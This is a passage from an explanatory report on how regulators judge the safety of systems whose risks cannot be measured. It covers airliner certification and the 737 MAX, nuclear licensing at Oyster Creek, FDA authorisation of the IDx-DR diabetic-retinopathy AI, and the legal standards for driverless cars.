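| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope, or a few people may die | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

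The verbal definition takes priority over the number. A condition is extremely improbable if nobody expects it to happen during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are imprecise. But it will not accept a low figure on its own if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and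 gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 10% chance of happening at least once. If the aircraft had 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet would be about ten. An engineer could then expect several of these failures to happen without expecting any particular one. Most conditions should be well below the limit, and the FAA stresses that its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

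### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. Engineers must assume that any single part could fail on any flight. If they cannot show that two failures are independent, they must treat them as a single failure.

Backup equipment also makes very small probabilities easier to support with evidence. Suppose an aircraft can fly on either of two hydraulic pumps, and each pump fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both pumps failing in the same hour is about 1 in 10 billion. By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support the failure rate for one pump with 95% confidence, and the manufacturer could spread those hours over many pumps.

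The calculation assumes that both pumps work at the start of the hour. If one can break without anybody noticing, the aircraft may fly for months with no backup. The FAA acknowledged that its previous rule did not prevent this kind of design. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit how long the rest can last. To stay within one in a billion with pumps this reliable, an aircraft could fly with a hidden failure for no more than 1 in every 10,000 hours, so someone would have to check the backup pump about every 10 hours.

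The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe protects passengers even when engineers have badly underestimated a probability, so it reduces risk that no one has quantified. The FAA makes an exception for failures that "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" will not occur, and it forbids engineers to use probabilities to justify an exception. This test resembles Rushby's realistic version of indefeasibility, which also depends on what informed people can imagine.

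The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment from the probability rule because people evacuate aircraft in so many different circumstances that the agency could not define scenarios for manufacturers to analyse. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of nonstop flying, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years. The manufacturer would have to start again after any change that might affect the result.

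For hardware, engineers can avoid this by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure rates, as with the pumps. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why this method does not work for software. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

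Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs from one program had reduced its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, that would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

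The software equivalent of a second pump is another version of the program, written by a different team. Suppose three versions run once a second and the system follows the majority, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the system could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

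People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so it's doubtful that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent ones would have. Such experiments can refute independence for unreliable programs, but they can't establish it for very reliable ones. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing probably wouldn't reveal it.

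Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a successful test. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion hours, they would first need to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

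A developer's good record helps only a little. If a method has produced n successful systems and no failures, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes would therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth system. But a "success" here is a system that actually meets the one-in-a-billion target, and confirming even one would take far more testing time than any manufacturer has.

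Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might build software this reliable, but "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been in use for a very long time. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that certifiers must know a system is safe. The software could be reliable enough, and the engineers could have done everything right, but nobody would be entitled to say so on the day the aircraft enters service.

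Looking back on the paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that its basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this only made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that marks each test as passed or failed is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could claim for software, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

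### Software gets a list of objectives

Regulators deal with the problem by not requiring a probability for software errors. DO-178, the aviation industry's software guidelines, explained in the 1980s that no available method could estimate such probabilities with enough confidence. The current edition, DO-178C, assigns software a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives. Level D software must meet 26, and Level E software, whose failure would not affect safety, has none to meet.

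The objectives concern how developers write and check the software. For example, developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it, and people other than the author must check much of the most critical work. At Level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software permits reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, tests must show that reverse thrust is blocked when either condition alone is false.

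A certifier can know that a team has met all 71 objectives, but inferring the risk from that is much harder. Suppose engineers calculate that hardware failures would make a flight-control system fail catastrophically 4 times in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. The calculation doesn't include the further risk from software, so part of the aircraft's residual risk remains unquantified, even though the certificate seems to rest on a precise threshold.

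Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low probability of catastrophic failure and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later found people citing their paper to defend this practice, arguing that nobody should demand the impossible. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the industry had collected little evidence of how well the recommended methods work, and that nobody, for instance, was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

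In their view, good development practice is evidence that software has no faults, so it bears on p in Rushby's survival formula. It provides little evidence of how often faulty software would fail.

### Knowing in advance or learning from experience

Airliners rarely crash, so regulators and manufacturers must be doing something right. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that tests and calculations cannot explain this record, because they cannot establish such extreme reliability beforehand. Engineers have to judge whether a test resembles real flight and whether backups are truly independent, and some of those judgments will be wrong in ways nobody could have foreseen.

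One of Downer's examples is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988. Engineers had expected a growing crack to open a small flap in the aircraft's skin and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up. The engineers' expectation was reasonable given what they knew, and more careful paperwork would not have corrected it.

According to Downer, airliners became reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly, flew them for vast numbers of hours and investigated every accident. Regulators can trust a new model to the extent that it resembles older ones with known safety records. Regulators learned the risk from experience, including crashes, although the formal calculations give the impression that they knew it in advance.

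The FAA's guidance partly supports this account. The FAA accepts good service experience with a closely similar system as evidence about a new one. It also defends the Concorde figures by pointing out that aircraft designed under this guidance have been acceptably safe in service. But nobody has a good way to measure similarity between programs. Littlewood and Strigini cannot say whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that carries out the pilot's commands in flight. They also warn that a small improvement to a complex system can introduce a new fault.

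Rushby gives more credit to engineers' work before certification. He takes the "entire operational life" of an aircraft type to be between 100 million and a billion flights. As with the forklift's braking software, he combines 90% confidence that the software has no faults with a record of safe use. Developers start that record with tests and trial flights, and airlines extend it in regular service. Rushby considers this the only credible scientific account of how certification works, and challenges people who reject probabilities to produce a better one.

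On this account too, the first passengers fly before most of the evidence exists. Ten million safe flights would support a prediction about 100 million, but a new airliner has made only a tiny fraction of that number. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident no more than once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A flight on a new model then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. As with the forklift's safety argument, nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so a second, weaker argument can be very useful. If engineers could show that even a bad model would have an accident no more than once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

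Safe service soon rules out the worst designs. In Strigini's example, a model that completes its first 1,000 flights without an accident is almost certainly one of the good ones, and its estimated risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. But a model with a subtler defect, which causes an accident on average once every 100,000 flights, has a 99% chance of completing those flights safely. Airlines would have to fly it far more often before the defect was likely to show up in its record.

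Downer and Rushby agree that experience is essential and disagree mainly about how much anyone can know without it. The service record can't show who is right, because successful airliners have both been rigorously assured and closely resembled earlier designs. The disagreement matters most for a radically new aircraft. Rushby could still have considerable confidence in it if the assurance work was good, whereas Downer would say that regulators had little basis for confidence.

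### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, updated an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s. Its larger engines affected how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

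MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single failure could set it off. The rules allowed this because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. The limit for major failure conditions is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and the ban on single failures does not apply to them.

Boeing chose this classification because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the other warnings the same sensor fault would produce. The day before the first crash, a different crew on the same aircraft had encountered the fault, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. Some pilots could therefore respond as Boeing expected, but its analysis was valid only if practically all of them did.

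Suppose the sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew recovers, the fault never causes a crash. If 1 crew in 100 fails to recover, the fault causes a crash about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. In that case, the ban on single failures would have ruled out the design anyway.

DO-178C's objectives help establish that software meets its requirements. MCAS did essentially what its requirements specified, so the software's assurance level offered no protection. Two of the four claims that Rushby separates were false: that the requirements were right, and that the assumptions about the world, including the pilots, were true.

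Rushby writes that Boeing seems to have broken every principle of safety engineering with MCAS, and argues that such lapses don't refute his account of how certification works when people do it properly. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether people did it properly. The regulator's probability that the software is free from faults must also allow for the chance that the manufacturer cut corners. The MAX is also a problem for Downer, because it had a very long line of similar predecessors, yet decades of experience with older 737s provided no evidence about the new software.

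A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told the FAA. The certificate fails the knowledge norm because the aircraft was not safe. Whether it meets a rule of justified belief depends on whose belief is assessed. Boeing had evidence that undermined its claim about pilots, while the FAA could say it had seen no such evidence, although it could have asked for more.

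Congress then told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA now advises manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise each warning, and to consider what happens if they act late or not at all. It still doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If specialists judge that pilots can recognise a failure and deal with it without excessive work, the analysis may assume that they will, which in effect gives their success a probability of 1.

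### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning makes it harder to use lists of objectives. Developers train the software on examples instead of writing instructions for each requirement, so they can't point to the part of a neural network that carries out a particular one. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also notes that such systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings or data quality.

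EASA would solve this by extending assurance to the data and the training. A developer would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, test how well the system performs on new cases and monitor it in service. EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations, and wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. If people fully and independently check everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need approval.

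EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | Role of the AI | EASA's work so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without affecting decisions | Outside the 2025 proposal |
| 1 | Assists a person | Proposed specifications, November 2025 |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Proposed specifications, November 2025 |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Draft guidance, June 2026 |

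The 2025 proposal is meant to apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. It excludes generative AI, systems based on written rules or stored knowledge, systems that combine these with learning, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The draft guidance that EASA released in June 2026 begins to address reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and Level 3, but is not binding.

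The FAA has published less detailed plans. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes to start with low-risk uses and build on experience with them. It also separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in flight, which may come to differ from the software the FAA examined.

The zero-failure rule applies to images as well as flight hours. Developers can measure how often a trained system makes mistakes on test data, but to show that a camera system misidentifies a runway less than once in a billion images, they would need about 3 billion images without an error. Successive frames from the same landing would not count separately.

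The proposed specifications avoid the need for such reliability partly by keeping a person involved. If a Level 2 system makes a mistake that could destroy the aircraft, the safety analysis may depend on the pilot noticing it in time, as Boeing's analysis of MCAS did. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that people may trust a system too much. A manufacturer would therefore need evidence of how pilots behave after thousands of uneventful hours with the AI, which is hard to get before the aircraft enters service.

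## American reactors and medical devices: "reasonable assurance"

Airliner regulators set a numerical limit for catastrophic failures but exempt software from it. Two other American agencies use a standard called reasonable assurance, which has no numerical limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance of safety before it licenses a reactor, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find it before it approves a high-risk or novel medical device.

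### What the NRC has to find

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may license a reactor to operate only if it finds that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The word "will" seems to require knowledge. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court let the NRC's predecessor permit the construction of a reactor on a finding of reasonable assurance, because the agency would still have to find that the reactor would provide adequate protection before it could operate.

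The NRC's regulations now use "reasonable assurance" for operation too, and lawyers generally treat the phrase as equivalent to the Act's wording. The D.C. Circuit (1975), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the NRC, called it the "hallmark" of many of the agency's safety rules. In 1987 the same court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, although a British company may consider cost when it argues that its risk is ALARP.

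### The Oyster Creek decision

The NRC had to say what reasonable assurance means when the owner of Oyster Creek, a nuclear power station in New Jersey, applied to run it for 20 years beyond 2009. A steel liner surrounds the reactor and helps contain radioactive material in an accident. In the 1980s engineers found that damp sand had corroded part of the liner. They removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy, and the owner later promised to measure its thickness every four years. Six citizens' groups argued that the owner should measure it more often.

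A licensing board heard the evidence. To meet the plant's requirements, the liner had to average at least 0.736 inches thick in the affected region, enough to withstand twice the stress of a severe hypothetical accident. The thinnest area averaged 0.800 inches, a margin of 0.064 inches. The board expected no further corrosion, and thought any water would run to the bottom of the region, where the margin was at least 0.229 inches.

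| Assumed corrosion per year | Loss between measurements | Within the margin at the thinnest area (0.064 inches)? | Within the margin at the bottom (0.229 inches)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 inches (the board's highest estimate) | 0.014 inches | Yes | Yes |
| 0.039 inches (the groups' estimate) | 0.156 inches | No | Yes |

The board concluded that measuring every four years would be enough even at the groups' corrosion rate, which it considered far too high. As the table shows, if the steel corroded continuously at that rate, measuring every four years would be enough only for corrosion near the bottom.

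The groups appealed, arguing that reasonable assurance required 95% confidence that the liner would stay thick enough. They said the owner and the NRC's staff had accepted this figure. In *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), the NRC's commissioners replied that neither had accepted it, and that both had testified that no rule, engineering code or industry practice called for it. The commissioners held that reasonable assurance depends on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case" and on compliance with the regulations, and is not equivalent to 95% confidence or any other percentage. The owner must show compliance by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that compliance is more likely than not.

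The owner has to prove compliance with requirements that already include a safety margin, so a 51% chance that a reactor complies would not mean only a 51% chance that it is safe. A liner slightly thinner than 0.736 inches would break the rules but could still survive the accident, because the limit allows for twice the expected stress. The NRC therefore uses numbers in its engineering requirements, but not to state how sure it is that a plant meets them.

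This approach depends on the requirements being right, and the groups had tried to dispute those too. They cited a study by Sandia National Laboratories to argue that the liner should average 0.844 inches thick, so an area averaging 0.800 inches would fall short. According to the NRC, the study in fact supported the conclusion that the liner could withstand twice the stress. But the board had refused to hear the groups' argument, a possible defeater, because the calculation they were disputing dated from the early 1990s and they could have challenged it earlier.

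One of the board's judges, Anthony Baratta, thought there was too little information to know the liner's actual safety factor, although he agreed that it was likely to be above the required 2.0. He wanted the owner to do a more realistic structural analysis. The owner had already promised to do an analysis before the new licence period began, and the commissioners told their staff to check it thoroughly, but the board's majority had said that the renewal did not depend on it. The NRC could therefore find reasonable assurance even though one of its own judges thought the liner's actual safety factor was unknown.

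### Water where nobody expected it

The board had also believed that the owner's precautions would keep water away from the liner. In late 2008, after the board's decision but before the commissioners ruled, a protective coating came loose during refuelling and water reached four of the ten bays around the liner. Someone had left a drain valve closed, and two of the five tubes that should have carried leaks to monitoring bottles were disconnected. Workers noticed the water only because they were behind schedule and still in the bays. They also found small blisters in the epoxy, although a 2006 inspection had reported no problems with it.

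Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented in part. He would have renewed the licence, but he wanted the next full inspection in 2010, not 2012, because the owner had not shown that it could keep its promises. The majority kept the original date, pointing out that the board had found the inspections frequent enough even if the steel did corrode, and that the owner had agreed to extra checks wherever water appeared. The owner calculated that the steel under one blister had lost only 0.0034 inches.

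The majority's argument was fair, because the finding rested only partly on the belief that turned out to be false. But its other support depended on people measuring the liner properly and acting on the results, and the leak gave some reason to doubt that they would. The commissioners had the same inspection report and disagreed about how much reassurance it left. A 95% rule would not have settled the disagreement, because nobody had a statistical model of the owner's carelessness. The plant closed in 2018, so the liner never had to last the full 20 years.

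### The safety goals of 1986

The NRC does have numerical goals for reactor risk. It published them in a 1986 policy statement, prompted by the recommendations of a presidential commission after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Under these goals, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

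If accidents kill about 5 in every 10,000 Americans each year, the goal for prompt deaths is 1 in 2 million, half the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. But the goals are not legal limits. William Travers, then the head of the NRC's staff, wrote that the policy statement "was not a regulation" (Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The statement influenced other decisions, mainly through the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers ordering changes to existing plants.

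A reactor can therefore miss the goals without automatically losing its licence, or meet them and still break a rule. This makes sense if the NRC wants requirements it can check. An inspector can measure a steel liner, but a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million comes from a long calculation about accidents that have mostly never happened. The drawback is that people living nearby can't learn from a finding of reasonable assurance how large their risk is.

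### "Safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks

The FDA defines reasonable assurance in a regulation, 21 CFR 860.7. According to FDA (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks if people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

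The meaning of "safe" thus includes a judgment that the risk is acceptable. An implant that kills 2 in every 100 patients could be safe for people who would otherwise die within a year and unsafe for people with mild symptoms, even though surgeons know exactly how often it kills. In the ventilator example, the hospital could set its limit first and then check whether the system met it, but the FDA usually has to weigh the harm and decide whether the evidence is good enough in a single finding.

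The word "probable" also makes the finding easier to justify. If "probable" means probable on the evidence available at the time, the FDA can truthfully find that probable benefits outweigh probable risks even if the device later turns out to do more harm than good. In that case, the FDA would have known its finding was correct, but patients who took "safe" to describe the device itself would have believed something false.

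The FDA's rules on evidence are stricter. Valid scientific evidence can come from controlled trials, weaker studies, well-documented case histories or significant experience with a device already on the market, as long as qualified experts could responsibly conclude from it that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions cannot show that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

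The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) explains that the law requires "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance, and lists what the agency considers when deciding how much uncertainty to accept. These factors include the size of the benefits and risks, the quality of existing treatments, patients' own views, and how practical it would be to gather more evidence before approval. The agency may also accept more uncertainty if the manufacturer can collect the missing data after approval, but it warns that this is often difficult because patients have little reason to join a study once they can get the device without one.

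### An AI system that looks for eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if untreated. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for the disease in photographs of the eye. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to diagnose autonomously, so no specialist has to interpret the photographs. The FDA's public file, reproduced in *IDx-DR* (2018) by the consultancy Innolitics, shows what reasonable assurance required.

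The company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, so conditions were close to those of an ordinary clinic. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images, and three experienced readers graded them without seeing the software's answers. The company had set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears.

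| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198 people) | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 89.5% | 86.9% to 93.1% |

The published report, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, gives slightly different figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, and says the system exceeded all its targets. According to the file, the sensitivity figures differ because the company recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes to find more cases, and the 87.2% figure corrects for this.

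The specificity result is well above its target, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish with 95% confidence that the software meets that figure. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect at least 173 of 198 cases in about one trial in five. At the same detection rate, the company would have needed more than 700 people with the disease to put the whole interval above 85%. The FDA authorised the system anyway, which fits the NRC's view that reasonable assurance is not a confidence level.

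The figures also leave out 73 people who completed the trial. The readers could not grade the images of 40 of them, and the software gave no usable result for the other 33. If those 33 had the disease as often as everyone else, about 8 of them did. Counting those 8 as misses would reduce the sensitivity to 84%, just below the target. That would be too harsh if clinics follow the instructions to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. But *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, which compared the software with ophthalmologists' examinations, also found lower sensitivity and specificity after including patients without a usable image.

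### What the authorisation allowed and left unknown

The FDA allowed health-care providers to use the software with one model of camera, on adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It also imposed "special controls", conditions that apply to every device of this type. Manufacturers must train users, publish performance figures with confidence intervals, and warn that the software does not screen for other diseases. The FDA's assurance does not cover using the software to rule out glaucoma, for example.

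Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the rates in the file, the software would detect about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 95 people without the condition to a specialist. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what care the patients would otherwise have received. If most of the 100 would never have seen an eye specialist, many of the 87 detected cases might have gone untreated without the software. If all 100 would have seen one, the software might leave some of them worse off by missing their disease.

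The trial did not compare those alternatives or measure whether patients kept their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence for AI in this field concerns diagnostic accuracy, not patient outcomes. The FDA therefore had to infer the health benefit from the accuracy figures by assuming that patients would see a specialist and receive treatment. That inference is reasonable, but nobody had quantified the risk that patients the software wrongly cleared would skip later tests.

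Sensitivity also depends on what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes a test of the software on patients in a Dutch diabetes programme. The software's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the images by one set of European criteria, and 68% when they used an international set. An engineer can know both figures without knowing which criteria better identify the patients who need treatment.

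### Devices that change after approval

Developers usually keep changing software after release, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next. IDx-DR's authorisation included a protocol describing which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and would require a new submission. The FDA cleared a later version in June 2021 based on software checks and a usability study. According to Innolitics (2021), the company supplied no new clinical data and relied on the 2018 trial. Relying on that trial is reasonable if the new version analyses photographs in much the same way as the old one, which the software checks have to establish.

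In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes before a company makes them. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, and needs no new submission for changes that follow the plan. In its guidance on such plans for AI, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they intend, how they will develop and test them, and what new risks the changes might create. The FDA's finding therefore covers versions that do not yet exist. This approach resembles the process reliabilism that Kaas and Habli adopt, because the agency has to judge whether the company's procedure will usually produce a safe update.

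Repeated updates can weaken that procedure. Suppose a plan lets the company release any version that passes a fixed test, and a version below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tries ten substandard versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images each time. The FDA also needs to hear about failures in use. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends planning for this, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in practice.

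Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, is harder to assess by these methods. The eye-disease detector gives one of a few answers, and image readers can grade each as right or wrong. There is no comparable measure of sensitivity for a chatbot that discusses a patient's depression, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. The FDA consulted its advisers on generative AI devices in November 2024 and on those for mental health in November 2025, when it had not yet authorised any for mental health.

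Some medical software never needs a finding of reasonable assurance. The law excludes certain programs that advise health professionals, if they can independently review the reasons for the advice. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient toward programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exclusion, so the eye-disease detector would still need the FDA's permission. A program that drafts treatment advice for a doctor might not.

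### Weaker knowledge or a different kind of finding

One can read reasonable assurance as a modest form of knowledge. The FDA contrasts it with absolute assurance, as if the two were points on a single scale, and people who accept fallible knowledge already think knowledge requires less than certainty. Both agencies also insist on evidence that bears on whether a claim is true. The NRC wanted proof of the liner's thickness, and the FDA disregards unsupported favourable opinions of a device. The FDA can also withdraw an approval if later evidence undermines it. Moss's theory of probabilistic knowledge strengthens this reading, because under it Judge Baratta could know that the liner's safety factor was probably above 2.0 without knowing what it was.

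The argument that reasonable assurance is a different kind of finding from knowledge starts with how the agencies decide they have enough evidence. Imagine two devices with the same estimated benefits and risks and equally small trials. Each treats a serious disease with no other treatment, but one disease affects a million people a year and the other 10,000. The FDA could ask the first manufacturer for a larger trial and accept the second manufacturer's small one, because finding more patients with the rarer disease would be so difficult. That may be a humane policy, but the difficulty of running a larger trial does not make the small one sufficient for knowing that the device is safe.

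A defender of the knowledge reading could explain the FDA's greater caution about dangerous devices by saying that the evidence needed for knowledge depends on what is at stake, as in the example of the guest with a lactose allergy. But this doesn't explain why the rarity of a disease should matter when the stakes for each patient are the same, or why the Oyster Creek board refused to hear a late argument. Someone who only wanted to know whether the liner was strong enough would have listened to it, but an agency that has to reach a decision must stop hearing arguments at some point.

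The second reading therefore fits both agencies better, although knowledge still matters. Officials can know how thick a liner is or how many cases a trial detected, and a finding based on false measurements would be bad. They must then decide whether those facts justify letting people use the reactor or the device. For the eye-disease detector, the trial supported a sensitivity between 82% and 93%, and the FDA judged this good enough for patients who might otherwise have had no examination.

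## Driverless cars: "unreasonable risk" and the limits of mileage

American regulators ask for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor or a medical device is safe, where "reasonable" describes how sure they need to be. The driverless-car industry usually defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which applies the word to the danger instead. This definition doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable or how sure a company must be that its cars are within that limit. Driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles, enough to check some of these judgments against actual crashes.

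### Comparing the car with a person

Two other tests compare driverless cars with human drivers. One requires a positive risk balance, meaning that the cars do less harm overall than human drivers would over the same distance. The other requires the cars to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, who is sober, pays attention and follows the rules.

Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 10 people in a year, 8 in vehicles and 2 on foot. A driverless fleet covering the same distance kills 6, 1 in a vehicle and 5 on foot. The fleet has a positive risk balance because it kills fewer people overall, but it kills two and a half times as many pedestrians as human drivers would, and a regulator could fairly call that an unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a car needs more than a lower net risk to count as safe, and *Breaking the Tyranny of Net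 Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds legal and ethical objections to using net risk as the test.

The average driver is also a low standard for safety. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, states that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes. A car 20% safer than the average driver could therefore still be more dangerous than a sober driver.

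ALARP is stricter than these tests in one respect, because it can require a company to reduce even a reasonable risk. But *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that ALARP may be too lax for new technology, since there may be no practicable way to make the risk acceptable. HSE's upper limit on risk addresses this problem.

### What the law requires in late 2026

| Where | Test | Status in December 2026 |
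|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Not yet in force |
| Great Britain | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver, with better road safety overall | Act passed in 2024, principles still in draft |
| United States (federal) | No unreasonable risk | In force, but without approval before sale |
| California | No unreasonable risk to the public | In force, through permits |

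A United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need a safety case. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their cars after launch (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

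The regulation gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the idea of a careful driver. One company might compare its cars' crash rate with a selected group of drivers' rate, while another might test for particular behaviours, with neither approach presumed better. Two approved cars could therefore have met rather different standards.

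Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim is a positive risk balance. In June 2026 the government proposed ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), including that the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. The fleet that killed more pedestrians would fail that principle. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reported that the consultation would close on 9 September and that the final principles would go to Parliament in 2027.

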